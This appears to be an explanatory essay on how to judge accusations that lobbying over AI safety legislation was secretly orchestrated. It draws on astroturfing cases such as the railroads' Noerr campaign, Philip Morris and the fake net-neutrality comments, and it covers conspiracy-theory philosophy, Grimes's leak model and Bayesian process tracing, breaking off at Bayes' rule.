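# How to evaluate claims that opposition to AI safety measures was orchestrated

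## What is alleged, and the separate claims inside the word "orchestrated"

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed laws on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and technology companies, investors, researchers and campaign groups have fought over nearly all of them. Each side regularly accuses the other of orchestration, meaning that somebody planned and paid for opposition, or alarm, that looks spontaneous. This is a factual claim, so evidence can support it or count against it. The accusation can also have political effects, because a governor who believes that a flood of letters came from one company's public relations firm has a reason to discount them regardless of their content.

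The best-known dispute concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophes and made them liable for damages if poor safeguards led to a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Congress has debated whether states may pass such laws at all. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen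 Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Rival networks have since put money into elections, one backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the other by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

All of these disputes have produced accusations. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* called the veto of SB 1047 "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". From the other direction, David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to a firm's own advantage, for instance through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for the surge of state regulation.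 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A year later the accusations were broader. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) accused effective altruists of "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruists are members of a movement that tries to work out by reasoning how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI safety. Trump administration officials had been attacking the movement for weeks. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) described these attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit a much wider public anxiety before it turns into law. Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire'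 in AI data centers race*, reported a similar allegation about opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, allege that the Chinese Communist Party is using tax-exempt groups and social media against American data centers.

These accusations sound more alike than they are. Jacobin's is about an outcome. Sacks's is about a company's motive and its share of the responsibility. Wang alleges advance planning, and the two congressmen allege covert involvement by a foreign state. A document that proved one of these claims would leave the others unproven.

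### Lobbying, trade associations and political money

Lobbying is contacting officials directly to influence their decisions on laws and rules. Federal and California law require many paid lobbyists to register and report whom they work for, so much lobbying is on the public record. A trade association is a group that companies in one industry fund to speak for them jointly. A company can oppose a bill through its association without attaching its own name to the opposition.

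Election spending goes through other kinds of groups. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates but must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that can do political work and generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, so journalists call its money "dark money". The same people often run both. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz back, has a non-profit offshoot called Build American AI, which planned to spend at least $10 million on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* explains that only the super PAC has to name its donors.

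These vehicles can also fund one another. When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the group but not the group's donors. Wang traced such a chain on the other side of the debate, from the Jobs and Democracy PAC to its main funder, the 501(c)(4) group Public First, and from there to Anthropic. The last link was easy to find because Anthropic had announced its donation. A researcher can therefore tell from a group's legal form what it may keep secret, but still has to find out what its backers did keep secret.

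### Seven claims

The sentence "X orchestrated the opposition" can carry at least seven claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | What the accuser asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | The actors all opposed the measure | Public letters, testimony, lobbying reports that state a position |
| Parallel conduct | They did similar things at similar times | Dates, wording, choice of targets |
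| Contact | They communicated with one another about the measure | Emails, calendars, attendance lists, participants' own accounts |
| Agreement | They settled on a common plan | Minutes, shared drafts, a division of tasks |
| Direction and payment | Someone paid for the opposition and steered it | Contracts, invoices, grant terms, instructions, financial filings |
| Concealment | The sponsor or its agents hid that role | False statements of independence, orders to keep a name out, gaps between what people knew and what they disclosed |
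| Intended effect | The campaign changed the outcome, as its planners meant it to | Successive drafts, vote counts, the decision-maker's reasons, similar measures that met no campaign, records of the planners' aims |

A shared position is the easiest claim to prove, but it shows the least about whether opposition was orchestrated. Companies that would bear the cost of a law have a reason to oppose it whether or not they speak to each other. Such convergent incentives account for a large part of ordinary politics. Parallel conduct means that the actors also act at similar times and in similar ways, but the legislature sets much of the timing. Everyone who wants a bill vetoed has to write to the governor between the final vote and the deadline for signing.

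Contact is common inside any industry or movement, because people change jobs, sit on the same panels and belong to the same associations. Contact gives them the opportunity to agree on a plan, but it doesn't show that they did. Two lobbyists who share information about a bill over lunch have been in contact, but they have an agreement only if they also settle on a plan, such as one lobbying the Senate and the other the governor's office.

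Payment and direction share a row because accusers nearly always join them, but a funder can pay a group without directing it. A funder may pay a group because it already holds a view the funder likes, in which case the money helps the group reach more people without changing its message. To show direction, an investigator needs to know what the group argued before the first grant, who wrote or approved its statements, and whether it has ever gone against its funder's wishes and kept its funding.

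A front group is an organisation that looks independent but has an undisclosed sponsor that runs or funds it. Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public feeling. An allegation of concealment is clear only if the accuser specifies what was hidden. Build American AI need not publish its donors, but the heads of Leading the Future spoke for it in public when it launched, so its connection to Leading the Future was public even if its funders were not. A professor who writes against a bill without disclosing a consulting fee from an affected company has concealed a personal financial interest, which is probably worse for a reader weighing the professor's judgement.

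The claim about effect is the hardest to evaluate because it depends on what would have happened without the campaign. It also contains a claim about aims, because a campaign can change a law in a way that none of its backers wanted. For example, opponents who hoped to kill a bill may only narrow it before it passes.

### How proof of one claim comes to stand for another

People who allege orchestration tend to document one of the easier claims and then announce one of the harder ones. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an editorial from the site Issues & Insights that does this. The editorial noted that alarm about AI had suddenly become general in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher began to post about human extinction. It concluded that the panic "can't be organic", because in public relations "there are no accidents". Its only evidence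 is the timing, which has a plain explanation. The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in a thread of posts that drew 173 million views, and an event that large will get many people talking even if they have never heard of one another.

The figure for the views comes from Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), which makes the opposite accusation about the same weeks. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Every line spiked just after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people and groups with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political organisations, and Johnston concluded that this was "a concerted messaging campaign". The ties are better evidence than the spike because they show how the accounts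 could have coordinated. The spike has the same innocent explanation as the alarm, because a post that frightens some readers will annoy others on the same day. Johnston also reported heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and conceded that well-funded groups were working hard to publicise the risks of AI.

Personal and financial links can also lead readers to infer more than the links show. Wang examined an open letter of July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace of development, and traced the leaders of one of the two non-profits that had supported it through a 2015 forum account, a former post at a philanthropic organisation and a political donation. These links make contact among the people concerned very likely, but a "premeditated" effort would require a plan made before the events it was supposed to exploit. Crozier (2026), in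 *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Backing is evidence of payment, but the quotation marks around "independent" in the headline also suggest that the backers steer the groups and that the groups pretend otherwise. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, similarly presented a donor's funding ties alongside critics' talk of a "coordinated AI doomerism campaign".

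A singular noun can imply coordination without stating it. When Leading the Future launched, its heads, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and to erect a patchwork of regulation. State legislators, academics, parents' groups and rival companies may all want more regulation, but calling them "a force" presents them as one actor with one will, and leaves readers to assume that they agreed to act together.

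Even careful organisations let a title claim more than the text. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, examines election spending in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most readers will know the phrase "influence operation" from reports of covert propaganda by foreign states. The text, however, describes the spending as "an open effort" to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies, though some of the money went to groups that do not disclose their donors. The headline sum of more than $180 million combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's sides, although the two companies support competing networks, so it cannot be the budget of a single plan. Campaign Legal Center also says the spending has "the intent and effect" of drowning out other voices. This is the most demanding of the seven claims, and spending totals do not provide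 the evidence it needs.

### Three rival explanations

Many actors can come to oppose a measure in three broad ways, and an evaluator has to weigh the evidence for each.

- **Separate opposition**: several actors oppose the measure, each for its own reasons, without arranging it together.
- **Open coalition**: the actors plan their opposition together and do not hide that they do.
- **Hidden direction**: a sponsor pays for or steers opposition that is presented as independent.

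Separate opponents may share a position, act in parallel and even have a fair amount of contact. An open coalition involves agreement and very often payment. Leading the Future is a straightforward example, because its main backers and purpose were public from its first week. Only hidden direction requires concealment, so even solid evidence of agreement or funding cannot by itself distinguish an open coalition from a hidden sponsor. In all three cases, whether the opposition affected the outcome is a separate question, because uncoordinated letters may sway a governor and an expensive secret campaign may achieve nothing.

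Different explanations can also be true of different actors in the same dispute. Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, reported in 2026 on foreign messaging against American data centers, and distinguished "organic" opposition from opposition that was "coordinated" or "amplified", according to ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026). Amplification means that an outsider repeats and spreads an existing complaint. The outsider's accounts may be a case of hidden direction, while the residents whose complaint they repeat are a case of separate opposition. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area, mostly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. Foreign accounts could have helped to spread such a common view, but showing that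 they created it would take a great deal of evidence. ScheerPost worried that officials would ignore the distinction and dismiss the residents along with the foreign accounts. It is safer to judge separately which explanation fits each actor.

### Why coordination is not in itself wrongdoing

The leading American case on joint lobbying also involved a governor's veto. In 1951 Pennsylvania legislators introduced the "Fair Truck Bill", which would have let trucks carry heavier loads, but the governor vetoed it. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association then sued 24 railroads, an association of railroad presidents and a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, for conspiring to monopolise long-distance freight. They said the railroads had persuaded the governor to veto the bill, and that Byoir had generated much of the public outcry against trucks.

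The trial produced the kind of evidence that accusers in the AI debate seldom have. According to the trial judge, Clary (1957), in *Noerr Motor Freight v. Eastern Railroad Pres. Conf*, executives of the Pennsylvania Railroad discussed in May 1949 whether to organise motorists and other groups that would appear to the public as "completely nonrailroad inspired". That month the railroad presidents set up a committee on competing transport, with a subcommittee for public relations. Byoir then prepared material that the railroads paid for and that appeared under the names of independent citizens' groups. The trial record therefore showed a common plan, railroad funding and an intention to deceive, as well as parallel conduct.

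The railroads still won in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the justices held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, does not forbid people to join together to persuade a legislature or a governor, whatever their motive, even if they hope to ruin a competitor. The justices gave a constitutional reason and a practical one, which was that people who stand to gain from a law supply much of the information on which governments act, and silencing them would cut that information off. They agreed that the use of front groups fell "far short of the ethical standards" that Americans generally accept, but found that it did not violate the Act. The truckers had also hidden their role, by arranging for people in other industries to write to legislators without mentioning who had asked them.

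Four years later, in *Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a miners' union and large coal companies that had together approached the Secretary of Labor and a federal power authority. The justices wrote that such joint efforts "do not violate the antitrust laws even though intended to eliminate competition". Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. It does not cover a "sham", a campaign that only pretends to seek government action and aims to harm a competitor directly. Scholars still dispute whether the doctrine rests on the antitrust statutes or on the First Amendment, which protects the right to petition the government. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, lower courts increasingly take the second view and apply the doctrine to other kinds of lawsuit. The doctrine does not excuse bribery or exempt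 anyone from the disclosures that lobbying and election laws require.

The justices remarked that the railroads' campaign had been "highly successful" if one fully credited the truckers' version, as the lower courts had. But they did not decide whether the governor would have signed the bill without the campaign, because their ruling did not depend on the answer.

### Orchestrated, illegitimate, mistaken

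The claim that opposition was orchestrated is about how it came about. It is separate from the claim that the opposition was illegitimate, which depends on whether it involved means such as deception, bribery or a breach of disclosure rules. It is also separate from the claim that the opposition was mistaken, which depends on the measure and what it would have done. Accusers often treat proof of one of these claims as proof of all three.

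The railroads' campaign was orchestrated, and its front groups deceived the public, but its central complaint had some truth to it. Judge Clary, who ruled against the railroads, found that many truckers broke the weight limits fairly consistently because a $50 fine cost them less than a lighter load. He did not expressly find any particular statement in the campaign false. In his view, the railroads had taken a "dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it through emphasis and repetition. Determining whether heavy trucks were wearing out Pennsylvania's roads would have required evidence about the roads, not just about who was behind the campaign.

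Rejecting a conclusion because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Anyone can check an argument's stated premises without knowing who paid for it. For example, Jacobin's article on SB 1047 includes the charge that critics often argued against versions of the bill that did not exist. A reader can test that by comparing the critics' letters with the amended text, and the result will be the same whether the critics were volunteers or consultants.

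Sponsorship matters more when a speaker asks for trust. When a company tells a legislature that it will leave the state if a bill passes, outsiders can't verify this, and the company's interest in being believed is a good reason to discount it. Sponsorship also matters when legislators judge how widely people share an objection. Twenty letters from twenty small firms suggest that a bill would hurt in twenty places. If one trade association drafted them all and the firms only signed, they are equivalent to one letter with twenty signatures. A legislator who doesn't know this will overestimate how widely people share the objection, even if every sentence in the letters is true.

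The same distinction applies to the claim that AI companies invented the idea of catastrophic risk for commercial reasons. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) disputes this claim with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't manufacture the concern, since so many people outside them share it. It is weaker evidence that the concern is correct, because researchers can form an opinion independently of any sponsor and still be wrong about a technology that nobody has built yet.

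## How likely a hidden campaign is before the evidence is examined

A prior is the probability someone gives an explanation before considering the evidence at hand. Anyone who judges an accusation of orchestration has one, even if they never put a number on it. A reader who believes that industries run hidden campaigns against most laws will see two similarly worded letters as another example of one, while a reader who thinks such campaigns are rare will attribute the similarity to chance or a shared briefing. Both readers can correctly apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, and still disagree because their priors were far apart.

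### Whether to distrust conspiracy theories as a class

The claim that a group secretly orchestrated opposition to AI safety measures is a conspiracy theory in the literal sense. Philosophers disagree about whether that alone is a reason to doubt it.

Karl Popper made the best-known case for scepticism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and conspired to bring it about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended. He wanted social scientists to study the unforeseen results of people's actions. For example, after a year of amendments, a statute may differ from what anyone planned.

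In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Pigden (1995) replied that Popper had refuted a view nobody holds. On that view, conspiracies fully explain every social event, which implies that plotters always get what they planned. Even people who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must think plots can fail. Conspiracies could still be common and often matter even if that view is false. Pigden objected to dismissing an allegation merely because it alleges a conspiracy. A good reason for doubt would be specific to the case, for instance that the supposed conspirators didn't know each other or lacked the resources.

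Some scholars reply that Pigden misread Popper, who was criticising a method in social science, not belief in particular plots. On either reading, Popper's argument applies mainly to claims about what a campaign achieved. If plans seldom work out as intended, proof that somebody planned a campaign against a bill does not show that the plan caused the veto.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, gave a different reason to doubt theories that people have investigated for years without finding damning evidence. To keep believing such a theory, supporters have to suppose that the investigators and the press are part of the plot too, and their distrust spreads until they have no grounds for trusting anyone. Keeley's test is whether belief has come to require "more skepticism than we can stomach". An accusation that one company paid for a batch of letters starts well below that point, since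 it involves only the company, a consultant and perhaps some of the signatories. It gets closer if auditors and reporters examine the company's records and find nothing, and the accusers respond that the company must have paid off the auditors and reporters too.

Philosophers call people who distrust conspiracy theories as a class "generalists" and people who judge each theory on its own evidence "particularists". Boudry (2022) argues against particularism in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, but describes it as the dominant view among philosophers. Pigden defends it in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, arguing that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories "would be a political disaster" because it would protect real conspirators.

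Quassim Cassam reached a generalist conclusion with a different argument in his book *Conspiracy Theories* (2019). He separates ordinary claims about conspiracies, which may be true and well supported, from capitalized "Conspiracy Theories", which he considers speculative and amateurish and thinks function mainly as political propaganda. Particularists reply that this settles the question by definition. A reader of a new accusation still has to examine the evidence to tell which kind it is.

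Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that the supposed improbability of conspiracy theories depends on what people count as a conspiracy. Pigden counts any secret plan by a group to influence events partly by covert action. A trade association's confidential strategy call might qualify under that definition, and conspiracies against costly bills would be close to certain. Hidden direction is a much narrower claim, so the two claims need different priors.

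### Two hidden campaigns and how investigators proved them

In 2006, after a nine-month trial, a federal judge found that several major cigarette makers had violated RICO, the American law against racketeering. Summarising that finding in a later appeal, Senior Circuit Judge Sentelle wrote that the companies had "for decades conspired to deny the health effects of smoking". Before the trial, the two sides had spent four years on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

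That judgment concerned what the companies told the public about smoking. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) reconstructs a case closer to a fight over a bill, Philip Morris's campaign against a 1996 Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to disclose each brand's ingredients. Two months after the law passed, Philip Morris hired a public relations firm, Chayet Communications Group, to build a coalition of other businesses. The firm's president warned executives at Kraft Foods, which Philip Morris then owned, that regulators might turn to food next. In December he had lunch with 15 representatives of local companies and trade associations, many of whom sold petrol or ran convenience stores. The next month an employee in Philip Morris's legal department forwarded a draft of the company's arguments for Chayet to use, and a week later Chayet emailed the group a list of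 "facts".

The tobacco companies then stayed away from the public hearing. Petrol and convenience-store associations objected in writing, warning that cigarette makers would withdraw from Massachusetts to protect their trade secrets and that local shops would suffer. The associations had a real interest because their members sold cigarettes, and an observer in 1997 could reasonably have thought they were acting independently. Velicer and Glantz could show Philip Morris's part in the objections only because litigation had since placed the industry's internal papers in a public archive, which they searched in 2014, some 17 years after the events.

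The same archive held a plan for Vermont that included pre-printed protest postcards for restaurant customers to sign. Philip Morris apparently never carried out the plan in full, because the Vermont bill died in the legislature. The industry routinely recruited unlikely allies. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a 2016 analysis of tobacco lobbying, identified more than 50 coalitions with organisations that had no business connection to tobacco and could be recruited only through arguments about issues like freedom or fair taxation.

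The second campaign concerned net neutrality, the rules that barred American internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on whether to repeal the rules, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry-funded group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments and half a million fake letters to Congress.

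The group had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the firms were supposed to recruit supporters with online advertisements, mostly placed beside offers such as discounted children's films. Instead they copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One comment carried the name of a man who had been dead for seven years. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that one of the firms, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million fake comments. In 2021, Fluent and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million, and three more settled in 2023.

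James's office obtained internal documents showing that the campaign was paid for and that its organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. The office also found that the organisers had hidden the industry's role and ignored warning signs. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Even in one of the best-documented cases of astroturfing, investigators proved only some of the claims against the sponsors.

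Fake comments also didn't by themselves show that an industry, or any other interest, was paying for them. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side.

Internal documents were the decisive evidence in both of these campaigns, as they had been in the railroads' campaign against Pennsylvania truckers. In each case a lawsuit or an official investigation revealed them. Outsiders who saw only the public letters and comments would have had far less evidence.

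### Why the known cases do not give a base rate

The base rate of hidden campaigns is the share of opposition campaigns that a hidden sponsor directs. To calculate it, a researcher would have to count the hidden campaigns that nobody has exposed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, credits the philosopher David Coady with the underlying point that nobody can give examples of secrets that people have kept to this day, however many there are.

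The number of exposed campaigns isn't enough to estimate how common hidden campaigns are, because the estimate also depends on what share of them investigators catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators have exposed 20 hidden campaigns among 1,000 fights over legislation. If they catch half of all hidden campaigns, the true number is 40, or 4% of the fights. If they catch one in twenty, it is 400, or 40%.

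Hidden campaigns are hard to count even in the tobacco industry, which researchers have studied closely. *New image, same tactics*, a 2024 paper on the marketing of vaping, reports that Australian lobbying registers record front groups poorly, and that two retail groups refused to tell a 2023 Senate inquiry how much tobacco and vaping money they had received. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (2023) warns that the published lists of front groups are "by no means exhaustive". Tobacco also looks worse than other industries partly because litigants forced it to release its files. An industry that has never faced such a lawsuit may look better because it behaved better, or only because its files are still private.

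False accusations cause the opposite distortion. A correct accusation may lead to a settlement, a court judgment or a published history, while a false one often fades from the news and few people record that it was wrong. A reader who knows only the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often accusers are right. The same reader will also underestimate how many hidden campaigns have escaped notice, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

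### How fast secrets leak

People who doubt an accusation often say that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this intuition into a formula. He assumed that each person who knows a secret has a small, constant chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end the conspiracy. For a group of *N* people, the probability *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

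L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The quantity φ is the chance that at least one member of the group leaks in a year. More people or more time always raises the probability of exposure.

Grimes estimated *p* from three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. For each, he used the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of a leak by then was at least one half.

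| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

He then applied the lowest rate to some popular theories. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known that the Moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out within about 3.7 years.

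Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original paper, acknowledged that the formula holds only when the number of conspirators stays constant. If members die or leave, *tφ* must be replaced by the integral of φ over time. In the original version, the probability that the secret had already come out fell as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. The correction did not affect the results for groups of constant size, and Grimes used the general form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agreed that larger and older conspiracies are more likely to come out, but doubted that Grimes's model was the right one.

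Hagen raises more serious objections. All three estimates come from conspiracies that failed, so they may overstate how often secrets leak. The headcounts cover whole institutions, though many employees knew nothing, and people can contribute to a conspiracy without realising it. A leak also may not be enough to establish that a conspiracy exists. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency in 2006, but the surveillance became an acknowledged fact only after Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee deception lasted 40 years, whereas Grimes counted only from when penicillin became an effective treatment. Hagen concludes from this precedent that nobody can safely dismiss a theory of similar size and age. That goes too far if it means that a secret is likely to last so long, since one case shows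 only that it is possible.

Grimes had anticipated the first objection. He accepted that exposed cases might bias *p* upwards, but thought his very generous headcounts more than offset this.

For a lobbying campaign, the answer hardly depends on who is right. Suppose 50 people know that a company is secretly behind a coalition and must keep quiet for two years. The chance of a leak is about 0.04% at the lowest of Grimes's rates and 2.4% at the highest. The rate could be higher still, because Grimes counted about 500 forensic staff at the FBI while noting that only 28 agents were specifically involved in the misleading hair analysis. Using 28 instead of 500 raises *p* to about 0.44% a year and gives the 50 people roughly a one-in-three chance of exposure.

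Even then, the absence of a leak is only weak evidence against a hidden campaign. Someone who starts with a 10% prior for hidden direction and then learns that nobody has talked should lower it to about 9.8% using Grimes's highest published leak rate, or to about 7% using the rate based on 28 agents. Silence is stronger evidence against a faked Moon landing because so many people would have had to know about it. A company, a public relations firm and a few coalition managers can run a campaign that few people know about, and most of those who sign its letters need not know who is paying.

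Lobbyists may also need secrecy only briefly, since a campaign against a bill has to stay hidden only until the governor signs or vetoes it. Coady points out that a conspiracy can succeed and come to light afterwards. James published her findings on the net neutrality comments in 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal.

The model leaves out exposure by outsiders, which threatens a lobbying campaign more than an intelligence agency. Lobbyists leave invoices and filings, and people may notice that a public comment was submitted in a dead relative's name. If investigators have searched such records thoroughly and found no sponsor, that is much stronger evidence against the accusation than the silence of insiders.

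### Choosing a starting range

Open coalitions and secretly directed campaigns need separate priors. Open coalitions are common because trade associations exist partly to organise them, and companies facing the same costly law have good reason to use their associations. When a bill threatens a large industry, an evaluator can assume before reading any documents that some of the bill's opponents are probably working together.

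Hidden direction is rarer but well documented. Railroads, cigarette makers and broadband companies have all paid for it, and OpenAI's funding of a child safety coalition raises the question for AI companies too. Nobody has measured how often it happens, so any figure is a judgement. For a bill that would impose heavy costs on a rich industry, a reasonable starting estimate is a 5% to 30% chance that a hidden sponsor directed some part of the opposition. The estimate that one directed most of it should start far lower, because more people would have had to keep the secret and more groups would have had to oppose the bill without reasons of their own.

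Circumstances can move the figure within that range. A sponsor has more to gain from hiding its role if the public distrusts it, as Philip Morris knew when it chose to stay away from the Massachusetts hearing. A company already attacking the bill under its own name has less to gain, though it may still want allies who look independent. Concealment is easier through groups that don't have to name their donors.

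The last step is to calculate the probability of a hidden campaign from both ends of the range of starting estimates. Suppose the evidence is ten times as probable with a hidden sponsor as without one. A starting estimate of 5% should then rise to about 34%, and one of 30% to about 81%. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the conclusion still depends on the starting estimate. Stronger evidence, such as a contract telling consultants to keep the client's name out of a campaign, might be a hundred times as probable with a hidden sponsor. That would raise the two estimates to about 84% and 98%.

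## How to weigh evidence against rival explanations

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another, so evidence with a ratio of 1 favors neither. Most evidence in lobbying disputes is much weaker than a contract that requires consultants to hide their client's name. A piece of evidence may also count heavily against one rival explanation but have no effect on another.

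Political scientists and historians face the same problem when they explain a single event, such as a revolution or a change in the law. One method they use is process tracing, in which the researcher works out what traces each possible explanation would have left and then looks for them. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains that researchers use the method to establish both that an unobserved event took place and that one event caused another. Secret sponsorship of a campaign is an example of an unobserved event. Establishing that the campaign caused a veto is harder, and IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* warns that the method cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention.

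### Van Evera's four tests

In a 1997 guide for students, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four ways that evidence can test an explanation. They differ in how much an investigator learns from finding the evidence and from failing to find it.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Effect of finding it | Effect of not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
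| Straw in the wind | Moderate | Slightly lower | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Very high | Fairly high | Slight support | Serious doubt |
| Smoking gun | Often low | Very low | Strong support | Slight doubt |
| Doubly decisive | Very high | Very low | Strong support | Serious doubt |

Philip Morris's campaign against the Massachusetts ingredients law illustrates three of them. The written objections from petrol and convenience-store associations were straw-in-the-wind evidence, because encouragement from a cigarette maker would have made such letters only a little more likely.

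The claim that Philip Morris steered the objections also had to pass a hoop test. It could be true only if somebody acting for the company had been in touch with the associations beforehand, so proof that there was no contact would have refuted it. The claim passed because the company's public relations firm had held a lunch for local businesses, but cigarette makers have plenty of ordinary reasons to talk to the shops that sell their products.

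The smoking gun was an email in which an employee in Philip Morris's legal department forwarded a draft of the company's arguments for the firm to use. That email would be hard to explain if Philip Morris had no part in the campaign. But a company can run a hidden campaign by telephone, so an investigator who found no such email would have learned little.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare. Suppose a court orders a coalition to hand over all its accounts and correspondence with funders, and an auditor confirms that nothing is missing. Finding secret instructions from a sponsor would prove hidden direction, and their absence from a complete record would nearly rule it out. The tobacco archive is unusually rich, but even there a document may prove less than it seems to. The company's plan for Vermont is smoking-gun evidence that a plan existed, but only straw-in-the-wind evidence that the company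 carried it out.

Some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Mahoney takes an example from the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If so, women there should have had fairly high rates of literacy and survival. They did, and because those rates were unusual in India, this was real support for the claim. In a lobbying dispute, past contact between a company and its trade association is a very easy test, since almost any pair would pass. If the company is accused of buying the association's opposition, it must have paid or promised the money before the association took its position, a test few associations would pass by chance.

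Van Evera's labels are useful for deciding what to look for, but they can make moderate evidence sound conclusive. In one published example of a smoking gun, the political scientist Andrew Bennett gives the evidence a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Evidence that is only four times as likely if the hypothesis is true would raise a 40% belief to 73%. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider this too weak for a smoking gun. They would drop the labels because evidence varies in strength by degrees.

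### Bayes' rule and Fairfield and Charman's procedure

Bayes' rule is simplest when it compares two explanations at a time. In its odds form, it is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

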